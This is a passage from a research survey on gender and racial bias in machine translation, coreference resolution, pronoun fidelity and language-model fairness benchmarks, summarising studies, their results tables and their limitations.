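Women gained more than 75 percentage points, and men lost less than two. An automatic measure of overall translation quality rose on the women's sentences and fell slightly on the men's. These figures combine the effects of the corrected translations and the extra training term. The system's basic design stayed the same, so design differences can't explain the improvement, though they might in Fucci and colleagues' comparison.

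### Erasing gender from a text translator

Removing gender information might do less harm, or even help, when the text states the person's gender. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, so the correct Spanish is *la doctora*. A translation system that associates doctors with men may write *el doctor* anyway. Ideally, a developer would remove the stereotype from "doctor" and keep the gender information in "her".

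*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, the standard test of this problem. Its 3,888 English sentences were written by other researchers to test whether systems can work out whom a pronoun refers to. They include about as many women as men, and as many people in jobs stereotypical for their gender as in unexpected ones. After a system translates a sentence, a program finds the word for the person, such as "doctor", and identifies its gender from its form or its article. Native speakers agreed with the program on 87% of a sample, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (90%).

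In 2019, commercial translation systems often got a person's gender wrong. Google Translate gave the right gender in 64% of the French translations and 40% of the Italian ones. The best result for any commercial system was 74%, by Microsoft's in German. Every commercial system was more accurate when the person's gender matched the stereotype for the job. When Stanovsky and colleagues added "pretty" before the women's job titles and "handsome" before the men's, Google's accuracy in Spanish rose from 53% to 64%. The stereotypes attached to these adjectives helped in cases where the system had failed to use the pronoun, which already showed the person's gender.

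*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) tests the effect of erasing gender information from OPUS-MT, an open translation model. The researchers used it to translate from English into German, Hebrew and Russian, and measured accuracy on the 1,584 WinoMT sentences that go against a stereotype.

They applied erasure to the model's embeddings, the fixed representations it stores for words and pieces of words. OPUS-MT has three tables of embeddings: one for the incoming English words, one for the translated words it has already produced, and one for choosing the next word. The researchers tried the single projection from 2016, repeated projection and *LEACE* on each table. Without erasure, average accuracy was 48.1%.

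| Table | Single projection | Repeated projection | *LEACE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming English words | 49.6% | 43.2% | 43.4% |
| Translation so far | 48.0% | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| Choice of next word | 48.0% | 50.7% | 53.8% |

Repeated projection and *LEACE* lowered accuracy by almost five points when the researchers applied them to the table for incoming words, but raised it when applied to the other two tables. The researchers suggest that these two methods work best near the output because both are linear, but they didn't test that explanation.

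The size of the improvement is uncertain. With the best method and table for each language, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 61.9% in German, from 45.6% to 48.4% in Hebrew and from 41.0% to 41.2% in Russian. These best results average 50.5%, so no single method should have been able to average 53.8% on the same tests. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The researchers got the best results when they erased gender only from names of professions that the model stores as a single unit. That may be why Russian improved so little, since only 59% of the professions were single units in Russian, compared with 83% in German. When the researchers erased gender from every unit in the vocabulary, the translations became so garbled that they didn't score them. Erasing gender everywhere also removes it from words such as "her", but the garbling suggests that the edit damaged much more than gender.

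A manual check confirmed that the improvement was real but small. Single projection on the incoming words changed 184 of the 1,584 translations, and about 59 of those changes (32%) corrected the gender of the profession. Single projection and *LEACE* reduced translation quality only a little, while repeated projection reduced it more.

Even after the best treatment, more than a third of the German translations and more than half of the Hebrew and Russian ones still had the wrong gender. Weakening the link between "doctor" and men doesn't ensure that a model connects "doctor" with "her". The experiment edited only the embeddings, not the later representations where the model combines a job with a pronoun. Researchers have since tried to erase the stereotype from translation systems while keeping the gender stated in the text.

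### Context or stereotype?

A translator can get the gender right by luck if the stereotype fits. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) therefore paired WinoMT sentences that differed only in using "he" or "she", and gave a model credit only if it got both right. They tested three related language models translating into Italian: Llama 2, a version of it trained further on translation data, and a version of that second model trained on examples of requests and good answers (instruction tuning).

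| | Llama 2 | With translation data | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences in a pair right | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Women's gender right | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |
| Men's gender right | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Masculine when the pronoun is "they" | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |

The last row comes from versions of the sentences that use "they" instead of "he" or "she". The text then gives no clue to the person's gender, so this row measures the masculine default directly.

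Instruction tuning weakened the default and made the model more responsive to pronouns, although accuracy on men fell by about six points from the previous version. The improvement for women was much larger than any from erasure in OPUS-MT, but the models and languages differ, so these results don't show which method works better. All three models have 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Newer systems may do better, but in September 2025 ChatGPT still translated "farmer" as the masculine *il contadino* in a sentence that called the farmer "she".

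A speech model's judgment of a speaker's gender can also depend more on stereotypes than on the voice. In *Voice or Stereotype* (2026), Liu, Mitra and colleagues asked five speech models to identify the speaker's gender in 180 recordings in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Synthetic male and female voices read first-person passages on topics that people associate with men, with women or with neither. The passages never stated the speaker's gender.

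OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio got the speaker's gender wrong about 2% of the time when the topic matched the voice, and about 90% of the time when they clashed. It could evidently tell the voices apart but relied more on the topic. The other models varied widely. Kimi-Audio made no errors on the clashing recordings in English and Spanish but got 55% wrong in Mandarin. All five models were more likely to call a speaker female when the topic was more feminine, regardless of the voice.

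When the models translated the Spanish and Mandarin recordings into English, they added no gendered pronouns, because a first-person English sentence doesn't need them. The study didn't test translation into a language such as Spanish, where the model would have had to choose gendered forms. It also used only one male and one female voice per language, and some of the models it tested are outdated. Still, access to the audio doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on the voice.

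### The objection to guessing from a voice

Several of the researchers who showed that voice improves accuracy don't recommend using it. Fucci and colleagues warn that a speaker's voice may not match their gender identity, particularly for transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. Conti and colleagues object that the practice treats gender as a biological fact a machine can detect, rather than a matter of behaviour and social life. A non-binary speaker may want neither of the forms these systems choose between.

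Using the masculine for everyone also misgenders people, and many more of them than relying on voice does. Suppose 500 women and 500 men each say one sentence about themselves, and a system classifies 20 of the women's voices as male and 20 of the men's as female. The system misgenders 40 people if it relies on voice, but all 500 women if it always uses the masculine.

But the 20 women whose voices the system classifies as male gain nothing, because both rules misgender them. The system now also misgenders the 20 men whose voices it classifies as female, though the masculine default was correct for them. Some of these men may be transgender, and the mistake can be especially hurtful to them.

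The studies above are not enough to quantify this. MuST-SHE labels every speaker as "she" or "he", and Fucci and colleagues report that little recorded speech from non-binary people is available for testing. The high accuracy that Bansal and colleagues achieved is therefore weak evidence about the speakers for whom guessing is most likely to fail.

### Asking, offering both forms and avoiding gender

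A system can avoid guessing if the speaker tells it which form to use. An early test of this, *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020), found that systems with information about the speaker's gender were up to 30 percentage points more accurate on gendered words than systems with only the audio. The best ones also learned to follow that information when the speaker's voice suggested a different gender.

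Bansal and colleagues built a version of their system with three settings: masculine, feminine and automatic. To make the first two work for any voice, they included training examples that paired men's voices with feminine translations and women's voices with masculine ones. Adding the settings lowered accuracy on women's words in Spanish from 87.1% to 81.1% when the system was set to automatic.

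A setting lets speakers specify their own gender, but it works only if they have a chance to use it. Someone subtitling an old interview can't ask the person in it, although a public biography may give the person's pronouns. A setting for the speaker's gender also doesn't help with "There is a doctor", because the translation depends on the doctor's gender.

Another option is to show both the masculine and feminine translations and let the user pick. Google Translate began doing this for some text in 2018. This works for a short sentence on a screen, but the number of versions doubles with each person whose gender is unknown, so a sentence about two such people has four translations and one about five has 32. Live subtitles and spoken interpretation don't have room for even two versions.

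The translator can also look for wording that doesn't show gender. Instead of *je suis né* or *je suis née*, it could write *j'ai vu le jour*, literally "I saw the day", which is the same for everyone but sounds more literary. SeamlessM4T once did this, apparently by chance, when it translated "to make sure" as *assicurarmi*, which has no gender. The reference translation had the masculine *essere sicuro*. Neutral wording is the only one of these options that can serve a non-binary speaker without a new grammatical form, but Conti and colleagues note that models rarely produce it unprompted.

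A system that uses neutral wording still needs to recognise gender when the text states it. If it used a neutral phrase for the doctor in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her", readers would not learn that the doctor is a woman.

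## What does a system lose when it resolves pronouns without gender cues?

To translate "The doctor asked the nurse to help her", a system has to work out that "her" means the doctor. This is an example of *coreference resolution*, the task of identifying which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. Search engines and programs that extract facts from documents use it too.

Gender often makes clear whom a pronoun refers to. In "The king told the queen that she had to leave", "she" is the queen, because only "queen" is a word for a woman. If a developer replaces the gendered words with neutral ones, the sentence becomes "The monarch told the monarch that they had to leave", and readers can't tell who has to leave.

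"The doctor told the nurse that she had to leave" looks similar, but the words leave both readings open. A system can still treat "she" as evidence. Suppose that the pronoun is otherwise equally likely to refer to either person, and let $p_n$ and $p_d$ be the shares of nurses and doctors who are women. Then

$$\Pr(\text{nurse} \mid \text{"she"}) = \frac{p_n}{p_n + p_d}.$$

In American employment figures from 2017, women made up 90% of nurses and 38% of physicians. If a sentence mentions one of each, the chance that "she" refers to the nurse is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.38), or about 70%. For a queen and a king, the same formula gives 1 / (1 + 0), or 100%, because gender is part of what those words mean. The nurse figure is an average over other people, so a system that always followed it would be wrong every time "she" was the physician.

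### A test in which gender never helps

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a test for this mistake with sentences similar to those in the translation test WinoMT. Each of the 3,160 sentences in WinoBias mentions two people by their jobs and then uses a pronoun for one of them.

Resolving a pronoun sometimes takes knowledge of the world. In "The lawyer phoned the secretary because she needed a file", "she" is probably the lawyer, because people phone to ask for what they need. In other sentences, grammar is enough. In "The secretary phoned the lawyer and then thanked her", "her" has to be the lawyer, because a pronoun for the secretary would be "herself". Both examples go against the stereotype, since women were 35% of lawyers and 95% of secretaries. If the pronouns were "he" and "him", the sentences would fit the stereotype, but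 the right answers would be the same.

Zhao and colleagues tested three systems: one with hand-written rules, one with hand-designed features and one neural network. All three did better when the answer fitted the stereotype, by an average of 21.1 F1 points, calculated on the links a system makes between words. The rule-based system had the widest gap, scoring 76.7 on world-knowledge sentences that fitted the stereotype and 37.5 on those that didn't.

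The training data were one source of the bias. In OntoNotes, the standard collection, more than 80% of the people referred to as "he" or "she" were male, and mentions of men were more than twice as likely to include a job title. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a gender-swapped copy of the data. They first replaced names with codes such as "E1", because otherwise the swap would have produced sentences like "John went to her house". They also replaced the system's word vectors with a version from which other researchers had removed gender bias.

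| Neural system (F1) | World knowledge, fits stereotype | World knowledge, against stereotype | Grammar, fits stereotype | Grammar, against stereotype | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| Names hidden | 73.5 | 51.2 | 86.3 | 70.3 | 66.4 |
| Names hidden, swapped data added | 65.1 | 59.2 | 86.5 | 83.7 | 66.2 |
| Debiased word vectors as well | 63.9 | 62.8 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 66.3 |

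Adding the swapped data cut the gap on world-knowledge sentences from about 22 points to 6, and the debiased vectors nearly closed it. General accuracy on OntoNotes fell by only 1.4 points, almost all of it from hiding the names. But the average score on world-knowledge sentences hardly changed, because the system gained about 13 points where the stereotype was wrong and lost about 12 where it was right. The system relied less on the stereotype but was no better at using the meaning of a sentence to work out who the pronoun referred to.

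Swapping gendered words does less damage than erasing them because the nouns and pronouns change together. "The king told the queen that she had to leave" becomes "The queen told the king that he had to leave", so the pronoun still matches the noun it refers to. Only words such as "doctor", which stay the same while the pronouns around them change, lose their link to one gender.

WinoBias can't show whether a system has kept this useful knowledge. The answers to its sentences never depend on gender, so a system that couldn't tell "he" from "she" would have no gap.

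### Hiding the cues one at a time

Cao and Daumé III (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, measured what readers and systems lose when gender cues disappear from real text. They took passages from Wikipedia that contained a pronoun and two names, and asked crowd workers which person the pronoun meant. They then hid four kinds of cue, separately and in combination:

- They replaced "he" and "she" with "they", "xey" or "ze".
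- They replaced each name with an initial and a random surname.
- They replaced gendered nouns such as "sister" with neutral ones such as "sibling".
- They deleted titles such as "Mrs."

In one passage, Mrs. Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt is the younger sister of President Lyndon B. Johnson, and "she" worked at the Library of Congress. After all four changes, M. Booth is the younger sibling of T. Schneider, and "they" worked there. A reader can no longer use gender to rule out the president and has to rely on the structure of the passage.

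With neutral pronouns, the workers were significantly less accurate and also less sure of their answers. Hiding names also made a difference. Hiding gendered nouns or titles had no significant effect, but only 49% of the passages contained a gendered noun and 3% a title, so the experiment was unlikely to detect one. Once the pronouns were neutral, hiding all the other gender cues made essentially no difference. Gender cues help readers match a gendered pronoun to a person, so "Mrs." doesn't help them work out who "they" refers to.

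Five coreference systems mostly followed the same pattern with lower accuracy. Their scores dropped sharply with neutral pronouns, and the score of a rule-based system from Stanford also dropped sharply without names. Part of the drop with neutral pronouns may be unrelated to gender, because these systems often failed to recognise "xey" or "ze" as pronouns.

In a longer version of the paper, Cao and Daumé III (2021) add that the measured effects are an upper bound. People write "her mother" when they expect the names to make the meaning clear. If the names had given no clue to gender, the writer might have chosen "Modi's mother" instead.

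They illustrate the different cues with variations on one sentence.

| Sentence | What suggests whose mother it is | When the suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| My brother and niece visited her mother. | The meaning of "niece" | The brother is a trans woman whom the writer still calls "brother" |
| Mr. Hashimoto and Mrs. Iwu visited her mother. | The titles | The titles are out of date |
| John and Mary visited her mother. | What people with these names are usually called | John uses "she" |
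| The nurse and the actor visited her mother. | A stereotype about nurses | The nurse is a man |

Cao and Daumé III call names, gendered nouns and titles risky cues and consider grammar relatively safe. (The last column of the table is not theirs.) The fall in accuracy shows that the risky cues usually point to the right person, so a system that drops them will make more mistakes overall. But some of these cues are more reliable than others. A writer who chooses "niece" or "Mrs." has stated the person's gender, whereas a name or a job only allows a guess. Even a stated gender can mislead a system that treats it as a strict rule. Two of the five systems failed to connect "she" with "the son of a military father", although the sentence allowed no other reading.

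### When a name can't predict the pronoun

Some people use "they", and others use neopronouns, which are newer alternatives such as "xe" and "ze". If a system discards the information that Mary uses "she", it can often still infer the pronoun from her name. No name suggests "xe", so the text is the only source, and a system that discards the pronoun given there will get it wrong almost every time.

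Many coreference systems used lists that match names to genders. Cao and Daumé III looked up the names of 104 non-binary people with Wikipedia articles in the most popular list. For the 41 people who used "they", the list gave "he" or "she" for about 70% and "they" for only 5%. For those who used "she", it gave the right pronoun for only 41%.

Cao and Daumé III also collected 95 documents, including fan fiction and articles about non-binary people, in which 35% of the pronouns were "they" and 18% were neopronouns. The best of their five systems reached an F1 of only 34%. All five detected at least 95% of the uses of "he" and "she", but on average the systems detected about 90% of the uses of "they" and only 13% of the neopronouns. Two detected no neopronouns. One system linked "they" to an artwork in which an artist carried a mattress around a campus, even though the text said that the artist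 used "they".

A system can use the right pronoun for someone without knowing their gender, because it only needs to remember which pronoun they chose. Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023) point out in *MISGENDERED* that pronouns don't reveal gender identity, since someone who uses "she" may be non-binary and someone who uses "xe" may not be.

### Does a stated pronoun override the name?

Hossain and colleagues tested whether language models could use a person's stated pronouns. Each test item stated the pronouns, as in "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and then gave a sentence with a pronoun missing. The model had to choose among eleven sets of pronouns. On average, the models were right 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns such as "xe". Their score on neopronouns was slightly below the 9% or so expected from random guessing.

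The name often outweighed the statement, even for people who used "he" or "she".

| Type of name | Stated "she" | Stated "he" | Stated "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 91.4% | 34.7% | 27.3% |
| Male | 44.2% | 92.1% | 28.3% |
| Unisex | 81.9% | 83.3% | 38.3% |

The models had at most about 7 billion parameters and had seen few neopronouns in training. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, the score of Meta's LLaMA 7B on neopronouns rose from 16.5% to 64.7%.

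Some later models have nearly solved the basic task. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeated it on five models available in July 2025.

| Model | He | She | They | Xe | All pronouns, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 96.1% | 97.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 71.5% | 92.5% |
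| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 55.7% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 46.5% | 88.5% |

The first four columns show results without worked examples. DeepSeek-V3 did even worse on "he" and "she" than on "xe", and adding examples largely fixed the problem, so it may have misinterpreted the task rather than the pronouns.

Tang and colleagues also gave the models a sentence with a name and a pronoun and asked whether the person was male, female or non-binary. When a female name appeared with "he", Claude 4 Sonnet gave the expected answer, "male", only 41.7% of the time, compared with 98.2% for GPT-4o. Claude's average over all the mismatched names and pronouns was 95.6%, which hides this failure because most of those items used neopronouns. The test is flawed because it treats a pronoun as proof of gender identity. Some of Claude's errors may have been "non-binary", a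 defensible answer when the name and pronoun conflict. Even so, its answers depended heavily on the name, which the prompt had not asked about.

A model that scores well when a task states the pronoun just before the gap may not do as well in ordinary writing. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that nearly all the models it tested, many of them older, tended to replace neopronouns with more familiar ones, most often "he" or "she".

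### Keeping the pronoun when someone else appears

Most texts mention more than one person. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) tested 37 models on short texts that introduced a person with a pronoun and later required the same pronoun again. Adding one sentence in between about someone with a different pronoun lowered accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points, while people get nearly all of these texts right.

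Suppose a model has to fill the blank in "The plumber was tired because they had slept badly. The customer was cheerful because she had slept well. The plumber said ___ would finish tomorrow." The right word is "they". A model that copies the latest pronoun will write "she", and one that follows the stereotype of plumbers as men will write "he".

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for all three tendencies inside ten open models. They transplanted parts of a model's internal state from one text to another and checked whether its choice of pronoun changed as predicted. They then modelled the score for each possible pronoun $a$ as

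$$\mathrm{score}(a) = w_G\,[a=g] + w_R(r)\,[a=r] + w_S(s)\,[a=s],$$

where $g$ is the pronoun stated for the person, $r$ is the most recent pronoun and $s$ is the stereotypical one. Each bracket equals 1 if the two pronouns match and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w$ show how strongly each tendency counts.

The formula closely matched the models' probabilities, with similarities from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Leaving out the stated pronoun barely changed the fit and sometimes improved it, so Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype. The evidence for that ranking is weaker than it seems because the formula gives the stated pronoun one weight but recency and stereotype three each, one for every pronoun, which makes them easier to fit. The stated pronoun alone also reached a similarity of at least 0.86 in nine of the ten models.

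Trinley and colleagues also found that the parts of the internal state that carried the stated pronoun overlapped with those that carried the stereotype, while those that carried the latest pronoun were fairly distinct. The overlap makes sense because the stated pronoun and the stereotype both link a pronoun to "plumber". A developer who erased the link between plumbers and "he" could therefore also weaken the link between this plumber and "they". Trinley and colleagues did not test such an edit, and they studied only "he", "she" and "they" in artificial English texts. They also note that reasoning models, which they did not test, make different mistakes.

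Researchers switched off individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. In the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, switching off the 11 heads that did most to link a person to a pronoun cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. In Qwen2.5 7B, switching off a single head that copied the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. But switching off the heads that copied the latest pronoun lowered accuracy in four of the six models tested, so an edit that helps one model can harm another. Each result is based on 50 texts.

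## Does ignoring race and other group differences make chatbots fairer?

The systems described so far often failed because they lacked information about a person or group. A chatbot can also give a worse answer when it has that information but treats the group as irrelevant. In January 2025, researchers asked Google's Gemini to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China and told it not to rely on stereotypes. Its first suggestion was Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor. They gave Anthropic's Claude a similar warning and asked whether the army could require more push-ups of John than of Mary. Claude replied that both had to meet the same standard, which the researchers say was legally inaccurate.

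Both examples come from *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, by Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025). They found that the models lacked *difference awareness*, the ability to treat groups differently where the facts or a stated value call for it.

### What fairness tests count as bias

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models and report that 32 of them treat any difference between groups as bias. The correct count is 30, because the published list includes two benchmarks twice by counting their parts separately. A typical test swaps one group for another and counts a change in the answer as a failure, so a model that ignored groups would get a perfect score. To pass one of these benchmarks, DiscrimEval, a model must even be equally willing to date people of any age or gender.

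The review also separates *descriptive* tests from *normative* ones. Descriptive tests cover facts, such as whether Togo or Sierra Leone had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010. Normative tests cover what people should do, so their answers depend on values. One normative question is whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party with a cash prize. The answer is the white American, based on the view that a dominant culture shouldn't profit from the traditions of a culture it has subordinated.

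A *correlation* test looks for associations. For example, researchers might ask a model to complete "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", then compare the jobs. More than half of the tests in the review were correlation tests. These tests don't specify whether the answers should match the world as it is or as it ought to be, so a difference between the jobs given for women and men isn't clearly an error. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that associates women with shopping may cause harm, but that it also needs to have learned the association to recognise the stereotype.

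### Counting right and wrong distinctions

Wang and colleagues therefore wrote only descriptive and normative tests, four of each, with 2,000 questions per test. The descriptive tests cover religion, occupations, American discrimination law and asylum. The normative tests cover harmful assumptions, harmful phrases, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. Half of the questions in each test require distinguishing between groups, and half require treating them alike. The counterpart to the war-bonnet question is about a tiara, which both guests should feel free to wear.

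Every question has three possible answers: one group, the other group, or no difference. The table shows invented results for a model that answers 100 questions of each type. Group 1 is the right answer to every question in the first row.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups should be distinguished | A = 60 | B = 10 | C = 30 |
| Groups should be treated alike | D = 10 | E = 10 | F = 80 |

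The two scores are

$$\mathrm{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} = \frac{60}{100} = 0.60, \qquad \mathrm{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E} = \frac{60}{80} = 0.75.$$

DiffAware (difference awareness) is the share of necessary distinctions that the model gets right. CtxtAware (contextual awareness) falls when the model draws distinctions where it shouldn't. A model that guessed uniformly at random would score 1/3 on both.

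Neither score is enough by itself. A model that picked a group every time, and always the right one in the first row, would have a DiffAware of 1 but a CtxtAware of only 100/200, or 0.5. A very cautious model that drew only ten distinctions, all of them correct, would have a CtxtAware of 1 but a DiffAware of 0.1.

### How the models did

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored highest on two popular older benchmarks, DiscrimEval and BBQ, with at least 0.95 out of 1. On the new tests, the same models rarely scored above 0.75 on either measure.

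More capable models, as measured by the MMLU exam, had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. In a comparison of five models before and after the training that makes chatbots polite and safe, both scores improved. Part of that gain may reflect better handling of multiple-choice questions, which models often answer badly before this training. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the training made difference awareness worse overall, as it might if it made chatbots reluctant to distinguish between groups.

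### Asking a model to be unbiased

Developers often try to reduce bias with a debiasing prompt, an instruction such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." Wang and colleagues tried four of these on three of the larger models, and DiffAware scores fell in nearly every case. They fell most on the normative tests, but also on questions of fact. After the prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither men nor women were. The exception was the asylum test, perhaps because the prompts made models more willing to accept that one of the groups had a case for asylum.

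One of the four prompts tells the model to respond as if the question contained no protected characteristics. A model that obeys it can get the war-bonnet question right only by luck, so a lower score there shows only that the model followed instructions. The result for the prompt about stereotypes is more worrying because that prompt contains no instruction to ignore groups. Models apparently take "unbiased" to mean "the same for everyone". That reading did no harm in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, where the right decision never depended on the group.

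The problem persists in newer models. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the four normative tests to ten models. They asked each question twice, usually adding an instruction to avoid bias the second time. DiffAware was lower after the second request in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and test. On affirmative action, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna dropped from 76.8% to 24.8%. These results average three versions of the second request, one of which only repeated the question, so they probably understate the effect of the instructions. In one exception, GLM-5.1's score on harmful phrases rose from 13.1% to 49.5%.

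Wang and colleagues wrote three prompts that encourage a model to take group differences into account rather than ignore them, including one stating that treating groups fairly does not mean treating them the same. DiffAware rose on the normative tests and hardly changed on the factual ones, while CtxtAware generally fell. The models drew more distinctions, including many that the questions didn't warrant. A general instruction can make a model more or less willing to distinguish between groups, but it doesn't specify when the model should.

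### Colour-blindness in people and in models

Many social scientists criticise "colour-blindness", the ideal of treating people without regard to race. Wang and colleagues cite the argument that people who disregard past discrimination will more easily attribute today's inequalities to innate differences. People may also avoid mentioning race to hide their prejudice, which does not remove it. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked whether something similar happens in language models.

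They compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, one before and one after alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. In the explicit prompts, they asked how much the model agreed with a statement linking "black" or "white" to words such as "grenade". In the implicit prompts, they gave the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and told it to write "black" next to one and "white" next to the other, without asking for an opinion. Other pairs contrasted pleasant with unpleasant words and innocence with guilt.

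| Share of answers linking "black" with the negative word | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the explicit bias, but the implicit bias became much stronger. Some of that increase may have come from alignment making the model's answers more consistent, which would make its existing associations more visible. A model that hasn't learned to follow instructions will give some answers almost at random, and random answers pull both figures towards 50%.

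A more serious difficulty is that "black" and "white" are also colours. Pistols are more often black than white, and English links black with bad things in phrases such as "black mood". When Sun and colleagues told the aligned model to consider the words purely as colours, it linked "black" with the negative word in 93.6% of its answers, almost the same as without the instruction. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, which made it clear that the prompt concerned race, the model linked the Black names with the negative words in only 38.5% of its answers. Chance would give 50%, so the bias against Black people disappeared and even reversed slightly.

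### Looking inside the model

Sun and colleagues agree that the aligned model read the words as colours, and this is the main part of their explanation. They tested the explanation on Llama 3 8B, a smaller model from the same family, using *activation patching*, the kind of transplant that Trinley and colleagues used to study pronouns.

First they ran the model on an implicit prompt and saved its internal state at the word "black" or "white". Then they gave it a second prompt, which asked whether the word "something" referred to race or colour, and recorded the probability of each answer. Finally they ran the second prompt again, but replaced the internal state at "something" with the saved one. If the saved state represented a colour, the answer "colour" should become more likely. They repeated this for the state at every layer and averaged the results into a score,

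$$r = \Delta P(\text{colour}) - \Delta P(\text{race}),$$

where $\Delta P$ is the change in an answer's probability. A positive score means that the state pushed the model towards "colour", and a negative one that it pushed towards "race".

| Source of the internal state | After alignment | Before alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| The same words, described as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
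| Racially distinctive names | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The aligned model's scores for the ambiguous words closely match its scores for colours and differ sharply from its scores for names, which is good evidence that it reads the words as colours. The evidence that alignment caused this reading is weaker. Sun and colleagues interpret the unaligned model's near-zero scores as a sign that it represented both meanings, but it also scored near zero for names such as "DeShawn", which have no colour meaning. It may simply have been bad at answering the second prompt. A separate method, in which the models described their own internal states in words, does support a difference, with 74.4% fewer descriptions about race after alignment.

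Sun and colleagues propose that alignment teaches a model to suppress bias when it recognises that race is involved, so a model that reads "black" as a colour doesn't suppress it. To test this, they took the internal states for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the aligned 8B model processed the implicit prompts. The share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2% on average. Changes to the early layers reduced bias most, and changes after layer 18 of 32 had little or no effect.

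The researchers also trained the model further on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms. When they limited this training to the first 20 layers, implicit bias fell to 42.3% and explicit bias fell from 61.1% to 11.5%. The model failed to give a clear answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. But many of the examples also taught the model about discrimination, such as employers enforcing workplace rules differently for White and Black staff. The training may have reduced bias for that reason, and not because the model learned to read "black" as a race.

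The insertion is the cleaner experiment, and it suggests that recognising race does reduce the association. But the figure stayed well above 50%, and a comparison with states from an unrelated phrase would help rule out the possibility that the insertion simply disrupted the model, whatever its content. The 8B model also had far more explicit bias than the 70B model, so recognising race could trigger less of the safety training's effect in the smaller model.

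Whether the original result counts as racial bias depends on how bias is defined. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. By that standard, a chatbot that pairs "black" with "guilty" is biased even if "black" refers only to the color. The results for names are better evidence of how the model would treat a Black person, and they showed no such bias. Sun and colleagues caution against taking the comparison with humans too far, since people may have strategic reasons for not seeing race that a model lacks.

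This result differs from that of the hiring experiment, in which removing race from a model's internal states reduced bias. In that experiment, the model had inferred each applicant's race. It apparently didn't do so with the word lists, so there was little information about race to remove.

### Do models already know when groups differ?

According to Zhang and colleagues, low scores don't prove that models lack difference awareness. A model has to identify that a difference is relevant and work out what follows from it. They argue that a model faced with both tasks at once defaults to the easier rule of treating everyone alike, just as people often answer an easy question in place of a hard one.

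Their remedy is a two-step prompt that begins with two principles from the philosopher John Rawls. The "liberty" principle gives everyone equal basic liberties, and the "difference" principle requires social and economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged. In the first step, the model decides whether group membership is relevant to the question and replies only "liberty" (treat the groups alike) or "difference" (distinguish between them). In the second, it answers the question.

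Zhang and colleagues compared the two-step prompt with the plain question, the request to answer again, the two principles without the labelling step, and a prompt with two worked examples from the same test. The two-step prompt had the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and test, or 38 if the worked-examples prompt is excluded. It beat the principles alone so consistently that the labelling step must have helped.

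But DiffAware doesn't count unwarranted distinctions, which increased sharply on some tests. The table shows four models' results on the affirmative-action test, where each model is asked whether there should be extra efforts to bring Black or White Americans into a given occupation. The middle column is calculated here from the published scores.

| Plain question → two-step prompt | Right group chosen when needed | Group chosen when neither needed it | Overall accuracy |
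|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.8% → 79.1% | 2% → 37% | 55.2% → 71.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 29.2% → 80.9% | 5% → 48% | 62.0% → 66.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.8% → 89.7% | 56% → 86% | 60.4% → 51.9% |
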